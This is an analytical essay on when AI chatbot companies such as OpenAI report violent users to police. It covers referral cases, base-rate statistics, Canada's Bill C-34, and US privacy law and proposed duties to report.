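A detailed plan is usually stronger evidence than an outburst, because it takes more time and thought. OpenAI reported a Florida man to the FBI after he repeatedly described plans to kill and sexually assault his ex-girlfriend and to harm her family. The OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, concludes that OpenAI's report plausibly prevented harm.

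According to a news aggregator's summary, *OpenAI reports Florida man to FBI over ChatGPT murder threats*, the man pleaded guilty to charges including aggravated stalking and written threats to kill, and received eight years of probation. The plea makes this a much clearer success than the Korean referral, though it doesn't prove that he would have killed anyone. It suggests that he was a danger to a particular woman, who could then take precautions. When a threat is against an institution, the police have no particular person to protect.

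A Brazilian case shows that a report to the police can go wrong even when there is a long record of conversations. Police in the state of Espírito Santo arrested a 36-year-old farmer, accusing him of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. According to Rijo, OpenAI told the FBI, which informed Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son.

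His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the omission could matter a great deal, because a user's sentence about killing someone reads differently if ChatGPT had just asked what a character in his story would do next than if he wrote it unprompted. Anthropic's newer classifiers score questions and answers together for a similar reason. An investigator who sees only the user's messages may have less context for interpreting them than was available to the software that flagged them.

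Other people plan without making any threat. In a South Korean case from the first half of 2026, a person suspected of a series of murders using drugs had asked ChatGPT about the fatal risks of combining drugs with alcohol. The police treated the records as an important clue that the killings were intentional, 环球时报 reported. A nurse, a worried parent or a person with a new prescription might ask a similar question.

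The question became incriminating because the police already had deaths and a suspect. Before the deaths, the question alone would have had a likelihood ratio only slightly above 1, and reporting everyone who asked it would have been absurd. Using chat records after the event is much more common. According to the same Chinese article, The Washington Post found at least 12 American criminal or civil cases in the past two years that used chatbot conversations as evidence.

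### OpenAI's 200 referrals

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. That is about two a day, or one for every four million of the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had early in the year. The published cases are therefore a small and probably unrepresentative selection, since journalists are more likely to hear about a referral that leads to an arrest or raid than one that an officer reads and files away.

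OpenAI added that the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", and linked to two news reports, one about the Brazilian farmer and one about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. If the farmer left custody on 13 August after 54 days, police must have arrested him around 20 June. OpenAI's referral came before that, so it cannot be one of the about 200 it made between July and September. The case may still be a good example of what a referral can do, but it is not evidence of the results for that quarter.

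Rijo noted that OpenAI did not compare the total with any earlier quarter or name the countries and agencies that received the referrals. OpenAI also did not separate threats against particular people from broader plots or report the number of false alarms. It loosened its referral criteria before February 2026, so figures from before and after the change would show whether it had much effect, although growth in the number of users and improvements in detection could also raise the total.

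The likely accuracy of the referrals depends on the type of threat. The earlier example assumed 100 planners a year, an estimate based mainly on mass shootings. At that rate, about 25 people would be planning attacks in any quarter, so even a company that found them all would be right in at most one of every eight referrals. People threaten partners and relatives far more often than they plan massacres, and OpenAI's examples include a father and a case of cyberstalking. If most referrals concern domestic violence, the share that are correct could be much higher.

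Two of OpenAI's other October measures may help before a case reaches the police. One automatically ends chats that fixate on violence, and the other temporarily pauses an account after several such chats. Both give a user less reason than a ban does to open a new account, because he expects to get his old one back, so OpenAI is more likely to keep his history in one place. However, both also warn him that the company has noticed his chats.

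Constantin reported that since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. The company is working on similar alerts for when it pauses an account because the teenager repeatedly discusses violence. A parent can ask what the words meant, lock up a gun or call a doctor, all of which are gentler than a visit from armed officers. An alert might also confirm what parents already suspected, since families often notice worrying behaviour before an attack.

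The alerts will miss teenagers whose parents have no linked account, and they work only if parents are willing to act. Rudakubana's parents, whose conduct the Southport Inquiry criticised, might have done little in response to one. An alert could also put a child at risk if the violent messages were about abuse at home.

Reuters reported in *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) that OpenAI also plans to restrict practical information about weapons and security systems for teenagers, even when a question appears harmless. The restriction depends on the user's age instead of their intent, and age is easier to check. An adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager can prove his age through an outside verification company, but he could not prove harmless intent in the same way. The restriction also gives less information to all teenagers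 who ask out of curiosity or for sport.

### Matching known images and judging intent

OpenAI made 126,597 child-safety reports in the first half of 2026. That is about 63,000 a quarter, roughly 300 times the number of police referrals it announced for the third quarter. Part of the difference is that federal law requires American companies to report child sexual abuse material when they find it. Detection is also much easier when the material is an image that somebody has already identified.

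Companies find such images by comparing the digital fingerprint, or hash, of each upload with those of known images. Suppose one upload in 100,000 is on the list of known images, and the system finds 99% of these and wrongly matches one harmless file in 100 million. About 99.9% of its matches would be correct. Wrong matches are so rare that the low base rate matters little here, although the same rate makes a detector of future attackers useless.

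The method also works on the first upload from a new account, because it relies on the image's history, not the user's. Companies can extend that history by adding fingerprints to a shared list, where each one can help all the other organisations. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes coordination across many organisations as necessary for this work. Sharing the names of people who have written violent fantasies would be much harder to justify, because most of them are harmless and the label could follow them from one service to another.

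A sentence about violence has no equivalent fingerprint. A company could list the exact words of every past attacker, but novelists and angry people would type many of them too, and a new attacker would probably choose different ones. An image matched by its fingerprint is also usually illegal whatever the user intended, so the reviewer doesn't have to judge intent.

The large number of child-safety reports therefore does not suggest that OpenAI could make tens of thousands of equally reliable referrals for violence. It could send that many names to the police, but to keep false alarms as rare, it would need a sign of intent as distinctive as a fingerprint, and research on attackers has not found one.

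### Numbers that outsiders would need

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, and new editions every six months. According to Rijo, it will describe the company's safeguards and include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but OpenAI has not committed to publishing referral counts by country, account bans or the number of chats that end automatically. The examples could help readers understand the decisions, but they would be poor evidence of accuracy because OpenAI will choose them.

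To judge a referral system properly, outsiders would need at least these figures:

- The number of users and conversations that the company scanned, flagged, sent to human reviewers and referred. These would show how selective each stage was.
- The number of referrals in every quarter, including those before a change in the criteria.
- The type of danger, such as a threat to a partner, a planned mass attack or a threat to the company itself, and the country of the police force.
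- The time from the message to the flag, from the flag to the referral, and from the referral to the first police contact. An average would hide the slowest cases, so the company should also publish the range.
- What the police found, including weapons, written plans or no sign of danger, and how many referrals they never followed up.
- The legal and medical consequences, such as charges, convictions, time in custody and involuntary psychiatric examinations.
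- The number of attackers who turned out to have used the chatbot, and whether the company had flagged, reviewed or banned them beforehand.
- The results of blind tests in which reviewers judge known cases, and how often two reviewers disagree about the same conversation.

OpenAI could publish the figures for its own stages, but it would need help from the police for the outcomes. Police in different countries keep different records, and some may be unable to share them. Even outcomes for a sample of referrals would be useful if the company drew the sample at random. For example, if the police followed up 100 randomly chosen referrals and found weapons or other evidence of planning in 12, outsiders could estimate that 12% of all referrals led to such evidence, with a margin of error of about six percentage points.

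That would only approximate the positive predictive value, and sensitivity would be harder to estimate. If the company referred 12 people who were really planning attacks, and investigators later found four attackers it had missed, its sensitivity would appear to be 75%. But the count would omit planners who gave up without telling anyone, so the true figure could be much lower.

Publishing these totals would do little to help an attacker, because they don't reveal which words trigger a flag. In a small country, a single referral might identify the user, but the company could combine totals from several countries or delay publication until a court case ended. Although privacy is a good reason to withhold a conversation, it is a much weaker reason to withhold the number of people the police visited and found harmless.

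## Canada's Bill C-34 and the dispute over a duty to report

So far OpenAI and Anthropic have decided for themselves when to report a user to the police and how much to publish about it. Canada's government wants a regulator involved in those decisions, and on 10 June 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, it introduced Bill C-34. The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission with authority over large social media services and chatbots. Much of the debate is about its ban on social media accounts for children under 16, but the bill also covers what a chatbot company should do when a user seems likely to hurt somebody.

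### What the bill requires of a chatbot

Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would apply to publicly accessible AI systems that hold humanlike conversations and could simulate a lasting relationship, such as friendship or therapy. ChatGPT and Claude would probably qualify even when someone uses them only for spreadsheets, because the definition depends on what the system can do. The cabinet would set the number of users above which a service is covered, and could add smaller services that pose a significant risk of harm. The bill would not cover a model that someone runs offline on their own computer.

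The most important rule for violence in Bill C-34, the House of Commons of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026), is section 51 of the proposed Digital Safety Act, which is the main part of the bill. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service. The service must suit the situation, be available at that moment and let the user talk to a human. The same rule covers suicidal thoughts and self-harm. The law firm DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) calls section 51 "almost certainly a direct response to the Tumbler Ridge shooting".

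Software can interrupt a conversation without any employee reading it, and can do so for a new user as easily as for a regular one. But the rule applies only when the user expresses an intention. It would have applied to the Florida woman who allegedly told Claude that she would shoot up a sheriff's office, but not to Livelsberger's published questions about explosives, guns and phones.

A suitable service may be harder to find for violence than for suicide. Canada has a 24-hour suicide helpline, but a man who wants to kill his former boss may need someone trained to handle threats to others. The bill also sets no level of certainty required before a chatbot interrupts a conversation. If a chatbot interrupts every novelist whose character announces a murder, users will learn to ignore the message.

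### Whether companies must notify the police

The bill contains no duty to notify the police. Section 17 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on when a company "should notify" the RCMP, what information it should provide and how. Chatbot companies do have a "duty to act responsibly", but the bill defines this as compliance with sections 49 to 57 and with certain orders on access to data, so ignoring the police guidelines would not alone breach it. The distinction between guidance and duty matters because, according to DLA Piper, penalties can reach C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, with higher fines for the most serious offences.

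The guidance could later become a duty. Section 52 requires companies to follow any future regulations on users who express an intention to seriously hurt someone. That wording looks broad enough to allow a regulation making notification compulsory, without a new act of Parliament. If victims sued a company that had stayed silent, a Canadian court might also treat the guidelines as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

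The bill sets a low threshold for suspicion. The guidelines will concern content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person, with no mention of an imminent attack or an identifiable victim. Van Rootselaar's first account could well have met this standard, although OpenAI decided in June 2025 that it fell short of the company's own threshold. But many harmless users could meet it too. In the earlier example of a billion users, only about 1 in 124 of the people who remained after both stages of review was planning an attack. The Commission would have to decide whether that risk is high enough to report.

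If 2% of those billion users lived in Canada, the RCMP would receive about 200 names a year, of which one or two would be planners. The police could probably handle 200 enquiries, especially if officers searched their own files first.

The bill is firmer about disclosure. Every regulated chatbot company would have to give the Commission a digital safety plan that includes its criteria, "if any", for notifying the police. The plan would also have to give the number of notifications, the agencies that received them and the circumstances. The company would have to publish the plan, leaving out the circumstances and anything that could prejudice a criminal investigation. It could also withhold trade secrets and confidential technical information, and might claim that its criteria fall into one of these categories.

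Even so, Canadians would probably learn how often each company contacts the police, and might learn Anthropic's unpublished threshold for doing so. They would not learn how many reports were false alarms, because the plan does not have to include what the police found.

### The bill's progress and its Charter Statement

Bill C-34 is not yet law. Geist (2026) reported in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* on 5 November that the bill was before the House of Commons heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November. Even if the bill passes soon, the police guidelines could take much longer. Jacob Mantle, a Conservative MP, told the House that, by the government's estimates, the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more before it could make rules or provide guidance.

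Canada's justice minister must publish a statement on how each government bill affects the Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The Department of Justice's statement, *Bill C-34* (2026), tabled on 19 October, explains the constitutional test for privacy. Section 8 of the Charter protects people from unreasonable searches and seizures by the state when they have a reasonable expectation of privacy. A law that authorises a search where that expectation exists must balance the person's privacy against the state's purpose and intrude no more than reasonably necessary.

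The Charter Statement is not a legal opinion that the bill is constitutional. In *Making the Case Against Its Own Bill*, Geist (2026) wrote that most of the statement repeats the one for Bill C-63, an earlier online-harms bill that never passed. The new analysis covers the under-16 ban and age checks, and Geist found it weak because it cites no evidence or case law.

Before applying section 8 to a chatbot company's report, a court would have to decide whether the state had searched anything. If OpenAI reads a chat under its own policy and then calls the RCMP, it may be acting only for itself. Canadian courts ask whether the search would have happened in the same way without the authorities' involvement. It would be easier to show that it would have under guidelines that companies may ignore than under a regulation that compelled them to report.

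The police may also need a warrant to read what a company gives them. In *R. v. Cole* (2012), a school had lawfully examined a teacher's work laptop and handed it to the police. The Supreme Court of Canada held that officers still needed a warrant to search it. An emergency can justify a search without a warrant, but a violent story from several months ago would be a weak example.

### The privacy objections

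The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, opposes the bill in its August report, JCCF (2026), arguing that it unjustifiably limits privacy and free expression. The report describes the chatbot rules as "unspecified" obligations that include monitoring. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* focuses more narrowly on the safety plans. It predicts that companies will take the request for criteria for notifying police as encouragement to disclose sensitive chats, giving police communications they would otherwise need a judge's authorisation to obtain.

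That prediction is plausible. If one company's published count of notifications was zero and a competitor's was 50, the first would look careless after an attack, even if its reviewers had better judgement. But companies already report users without the bill, and the public can't see how often each one does. Requiring them to also publish their false alarms would reduce the pressure to report more.

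The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* says that services would not have to monitor proactively for all harmful content and that the bill would not cover private messaging. The private messaging exclusion applies to messages between people on social media and other online services. It is less reassuring for chatbot users because it does not mention conversations with a chatbot.

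Under section 12 of Bill C-34, companies do not have to search their services for harmful content. But a chatbot can't interrupt a user who expresses a violent intention unless software checks messages for such intentions. The bill therefore depends on automated reading of live conversations, even though it does not require staff to search stored ones.

Critics of bulk surveillance object to that automated reading itself, because a company has to examine everyone's conversations to find a few dangerous people. Users may then avoid asking about an illness or an abusive marriage, just as some pupils stopped using monitored school laptops for personal questions. The best reply is that a chatbot already has to process every message to answer it, so an extra check that leaves no record reduces the user's privacy only slightly more. The loss of privacy grows when the company stores a risk score,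 lets an employee read the chat or gives it to somebody else.

### Why American companies may report users but usually need not

The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude are American, so US law affects what a Canadian rule can achieve. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally prevents companies that carry or store the public's electronic communications from giving the contents to others. One exception permits, but does not require, a company to disclose the contents to a government body if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. If there is no emergency, police normally need a warrant to get the contents.

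It is unclear how far the Act covers chatbots. Congress wrote it for services such as email and remote data storage. Its protection for stored data depends partly on the company having no right to look at the contents for other purposes, and some chatbot companies use conversations to train their models. Where the Act doesn't apply, disclosure depends on other laws and the company's privacy policy.

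The emergency exception suits a threat to attack a sheriff's office "right now". It is a poor fit for an account like Van Rootselaar's in June 2025, because a reviewer would have struggled to explain why the police needed the chats immediately. If the Act covers ChatGPT, OpenAI's looser referral criteria may approach the limit of what the Act allows. A Canadian guideline that did not require an imminent threat could create the same problem.

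The Act's definition of a government body also covers only American ones, which may be why the reports about users in Brazil and South Korea went through the FBI. A company that wanted to send the contents of a chat to the RCMP might need a different legal basis to do so directly, or might have to go through the FBI and accept the delay.

### When a company's search becomes the government's

The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches by the US government, but not from searches by a private company acting for its own reasons. If Anthropic reads a chat under its own rules and reports it, the police can generally use what Anthropic found. But the amendment applies if the company acted as an agent of the government. To decide whether it did, courts consider how far the government required, encouraged or took part in the search, and often whether the company had its own reasons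 for it.

In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the US Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal safety rules. It applied the amendment even to tests that the rules authorised but did not require, because the government had clearly encouraged them. A law requiring chatbot companies to scan every conversation for plans of violence would involve the government even more directly.

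A user prosecuted with the help of such a scan could argue that the government had searched his chats without a warrant or any reason to suspect him. If he won, prosecutors might be unable to use the chats or other evidence that the police found through them. Compelled scanning could therefore make some dangerous people harder to convict. The argument might fail, since the court in *Skinner* upheld the railway tests as reasonable safety measures, though a drug test after a train crash is much narrower than a permanent search of everyone's private conversations.

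Congress avoided most of this problem in its law on child sexual abuse material. The law requires companies to report material they know about but states that they do not have to look for it. Courts have often relied on that provision when ruling that companies search for their own reasons. Section 12 of Bill C-34 makes a similar distinction.

Whether police need a warrant can also depend on whether an employee has read the material. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched a user's email attachments to known abuse images, and Google reported them without anyone at the company opening them. A federal appeals court held that the investigator who opened them needed a warrant. If a chatbot company reviewed one conversation and sent the police the whole account, officers might need a warrant to read the rest.

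### Four models for reporting

The law professor Anat Lior has proposed a duty modelled on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, the ruling Mark Stacey relied on in his lawsuit against OpenAI. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at a university clinic in Berkeley that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could readily identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

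In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim when they determine, or by the standards of their profession should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. The best argument for extending this duty to chatbot companies is that the company may be the only one who knows about the danger. A phone call takes little effort and could save a life, and a company has a stronger reason to make one if it can be sued than if only its own policy requires it.

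The case also shows why calling the police may not be enough. The psychologist did make a referral, but it did not protect the victim. A chatbot company that learns of a user's plan to kill a former girlfriend might have to warn her too, but it may not know who she is.

Therapists see a limited number of patients and follow professional standards, while chatbot companies have hundreds of millions of users and no agreed standard for judging danger from text. California later limited therapists' liability to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims. Under that limit, OpenAI might have had no duty to report Van Rootselaar's first account, because nothing published so far shows that she named a person she meant to hurt.

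A duty to report could even increase violence. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states that introduced a duty to warn for therapists at different times, and estimated in 2014 that mandatory duties raised homicides by about 5%. This may be because patients avoided treatment or hid violent thoughts. Other differences between the states could explain part of the increase. A chatbot is not a treatment, but some users might similarly stop confiding in one.

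Tim Marple, the former OpenAI investigator, has proposed reports like those banks file on suspicious transactions. American banks send these reports to an office of the US Treasury. They are not allowed to tell the customer, and the law protects them from being sued over the reports. For chatbots, the main advantage is that a central office could connect reports from different companies. A person who asked ChatGPT about guns, Claude about a building and Gemini about explosives might look like a first-time misuser to each company, while the combined reports might reveal a worrying history.

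That office would also hold a large collection of private conversations, mostly from harmless people. Chats can reveal far more than the payments described in bank reports, including fears and fantasies that the user has never told anyone. The office could also receive too many reports to investigate. American financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 financial year, far more than investigators could follow up individually.

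Robert Diab, who argued against a legal duty to report users to the police, has suggested a separate body to sort reports before the police see them. Its staff could include threat assessors and mental health workers, who might arrange help for a suicidal teenager without sending an officer. The police would never receive the names of users in reports the body dismissed.

Such a body would need more information than the company has to improve much on the company's decisions. In Van Rootselaar's case, that information was in police and hospital records. A body with access to those records could have recognised the danger, but it would have become another part of the state holding sensitive files on people who had committed no crime. Without access, it would have had little more than the text OpenAI's reviewers had read. Threats of immediate violence would also have to bypass the body, because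 even a day's delay could be too long.

A framework from New York University would allow referrals after human review but rule out general monitoring. Human reviewers can recognise fiction or a bad joke that a classifier has mislabelled, and a company that has no duty to search everyone is less likely to become an agent of the state.

The difficulty is getting the right conversation to the reviewer. On social media, another user can report a threat, but a chatbot conversation usually has no other human participant, so nobody may ever see a first-time misuser's chat unless software checks it. The framework could work if checks during a live conversation did not count as general monitoring, but critics of bulk surveillance would probably reject that distinction.

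### What liability would encourage companies to do

A duty to report changes a company's behaviour through what it expects to pay for each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a user is planning an attack, *L* the damages the company expects to pay if he is and it stays silent, and *R* the cost of a report. A company that considers only its own costs will report the user if:

*p* × *L* > *R*

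Suppose, with invented figures, that *L* is $50 million and an automated report costs $100. The company will then report anyone with more than a 1 in 500,000 chance of planning an attack. Unlike the earlier cost rule, this calculation leaves out the harm a police visit does to an innocent person, because the company doesn't bear that harm.

In the billion-user example, the people flagged by the detector had about a 1 in 11,000 chance of planning an attack, so the company would report all one million of them. Human review would not change this, because even the people reviewers dismissed would have about a 1 in 110,000 chance, still above the company's threshold. Protecting companies from lawsuits over mistaken reports would remove one of the few things that might discourage them from reporting.

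The economist Előd Takáts found a similar problem in a 2011 model of money-laundering controls. When fines for failing to report are too high, banks also report transactions that are less suspicious, so the authorities receive more reports but can learn less from them.

Making a company liable only for dangers it knows about has the opposite effect. In the example, reviewers dismissed nine planners by mistake, and the detector missed another ten. Victims of the nine could bring lawsuits in which an employee had read the conversation, as in the Tumbler Ridge cases. Victims of the other ten would have a weaker claim because nobody at the company had seen anything. If the company switched off the detector, victims of all 100 planners would have only that weaker claim.

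A company could also avoid knowledge by deleting chats sooner or encrypting them so that staff could not read them. Both measures protect users' privacy, so it would be hard to prove that the company took either one to avoid liability.

The *Tarasoff* rule discourages this kind of ignorance because it covers dangers that a therapist should have recognised. But applying it to chatbots would push companies to search more conversations and report more people. In the United States, it would also let defendants argue that the state had forced the companies to search.

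Judging the company's procedure would be better than judging the outcome of each case. A regulator could penalise a company that left urgent flags unread or could not explain its decisions, but not one whose careful reviewer turned out to be wrong. Auditors could use blind tests with known cases to count both missed threats and false alarms. Bill C-34 goes some way towards this by requiring companies to assess, in their safety plans, how well their safety measures work.

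### Reading, keeping and telling

The options also differ in who reads the chat, how long someone keeps it and who finds out. Where a proposal doesn't specify a detail, the table shows what its model implies.

| Option | Who reads the chat | How long someone keeps it | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill C-34 as introduced | Software, and staff if the company considers a report | No fixed period for chats, though companies must keep records of compliance | The RCMP, if the company follows the guidelines |
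| *Tarasoff*-style duty | Staff who judge the danger | Probably until the risk of a lawsuit has passed | The police, the intended victim or both |
| Bank-style reports | Company staff, then a central office | Five years for a bank's copy of its report | The central office and the police, but not the user |
| Separate sorting body | Company staff, then independent assessors | As long as the law creating the body allows | The police, only if the assessors pass the case on |
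| NYU's framework | Human reviewers, but without general monitoring | At least until the review ends | The police, after human review |
| No new duty | Anyone whom the company's policy allows | As long as the company's policy and other laws allow | The police, with a warrant or in an emergency |

Human review protects people from mistaken police reports, but it lets a stranger at the company read more people's chats. In the billion-user example, reviewers would read the chats of about a million harmless people and spare 990,000 of them a report. Most people would presumably rather have their chats read by a reviewer than by a police officer, but they may not know that either could happen.

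Keeping chats for longer helps investigators recognise a returning user and lets outsiders check a company's decision after an attack. It also increases the damage a data leak could do and the amount of data the police can request. Bill C-34 would make social media companies preserve certain violent content for a year after removing it, then destroy it, but there is no matching rule for chatbots. A company could keep chats that led to a ban or referral for a fixed period and quickly delete those that reviewers had dismissed, but deleting them would erase some of the evidence needed to study attackers whom reviewers missed.

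Telling a user about a report to the police risks warning someone who is planning harm, just as telling him about a ban does. The bill forbids social media companies to mention such a report when they tell users how they handled flagged content, but its chatbot section has no equivalent rule. Canada's existing private-sector privacy law lets companies disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security, but requires them to inform the person the information is about in writing without delay. The Commission's guidelines would need to explain how this requirement fits with a confidential police enquiry. Notifying users after the police had closed the case would let harmless people challenge the company's record of them without alerting a dangerous user in time to change his plans.

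### A duty created by the courts

The pending American lawsuits could create a duty to report before any legislature does. *Tarasoff* was a court decision, and California passed its statute on therapists' liability afterwards. A court could reach a similar result without treating ChatGPT as a licensed therapist, but it would have to explain why OpenAI owed a duty to people who had never used its product.

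California law does not normally require a person to protect someone from a third party, unless that person has a special relationship with the dangerous party or the victim, such as a therapist's relationship with a patient. Courts also consider how foreseeable the harm was and how heavy a burden the duty would impose. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can argue that the flagged account made violence foreseeable to OpenAI. OpenAI can respond that a very large number of other users also write about violence.

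The plaintiffs could also argue that OpenAI took on a duty by choosing to review threats. Under American negligence law, someone who volunteers to protect others can sometimes be liable for doing it carelessly, especially if the carelessness increases the danger or people rely on the protection. But if courts applied that rule to chatbot companies, a company with no review team might be safer from lawsuits than one whose team made a mistake.

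The effect would depend on how the cases end. A trial judge's decision to let the claims continue would not bind other courts, but lawyers at Anthropic and Google would probably advise their companies to report more users. A ruling by California's Supreme Court would set the law for the state where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based. A settlement would create no precedent, though a large one might change company policy.

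If a court ruled for OpenAI because California negligence law imposes no duty to warn, legislators could still create one. But a ruling that accepted OpenAI's argument that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots might limit what Congress or a state could require.
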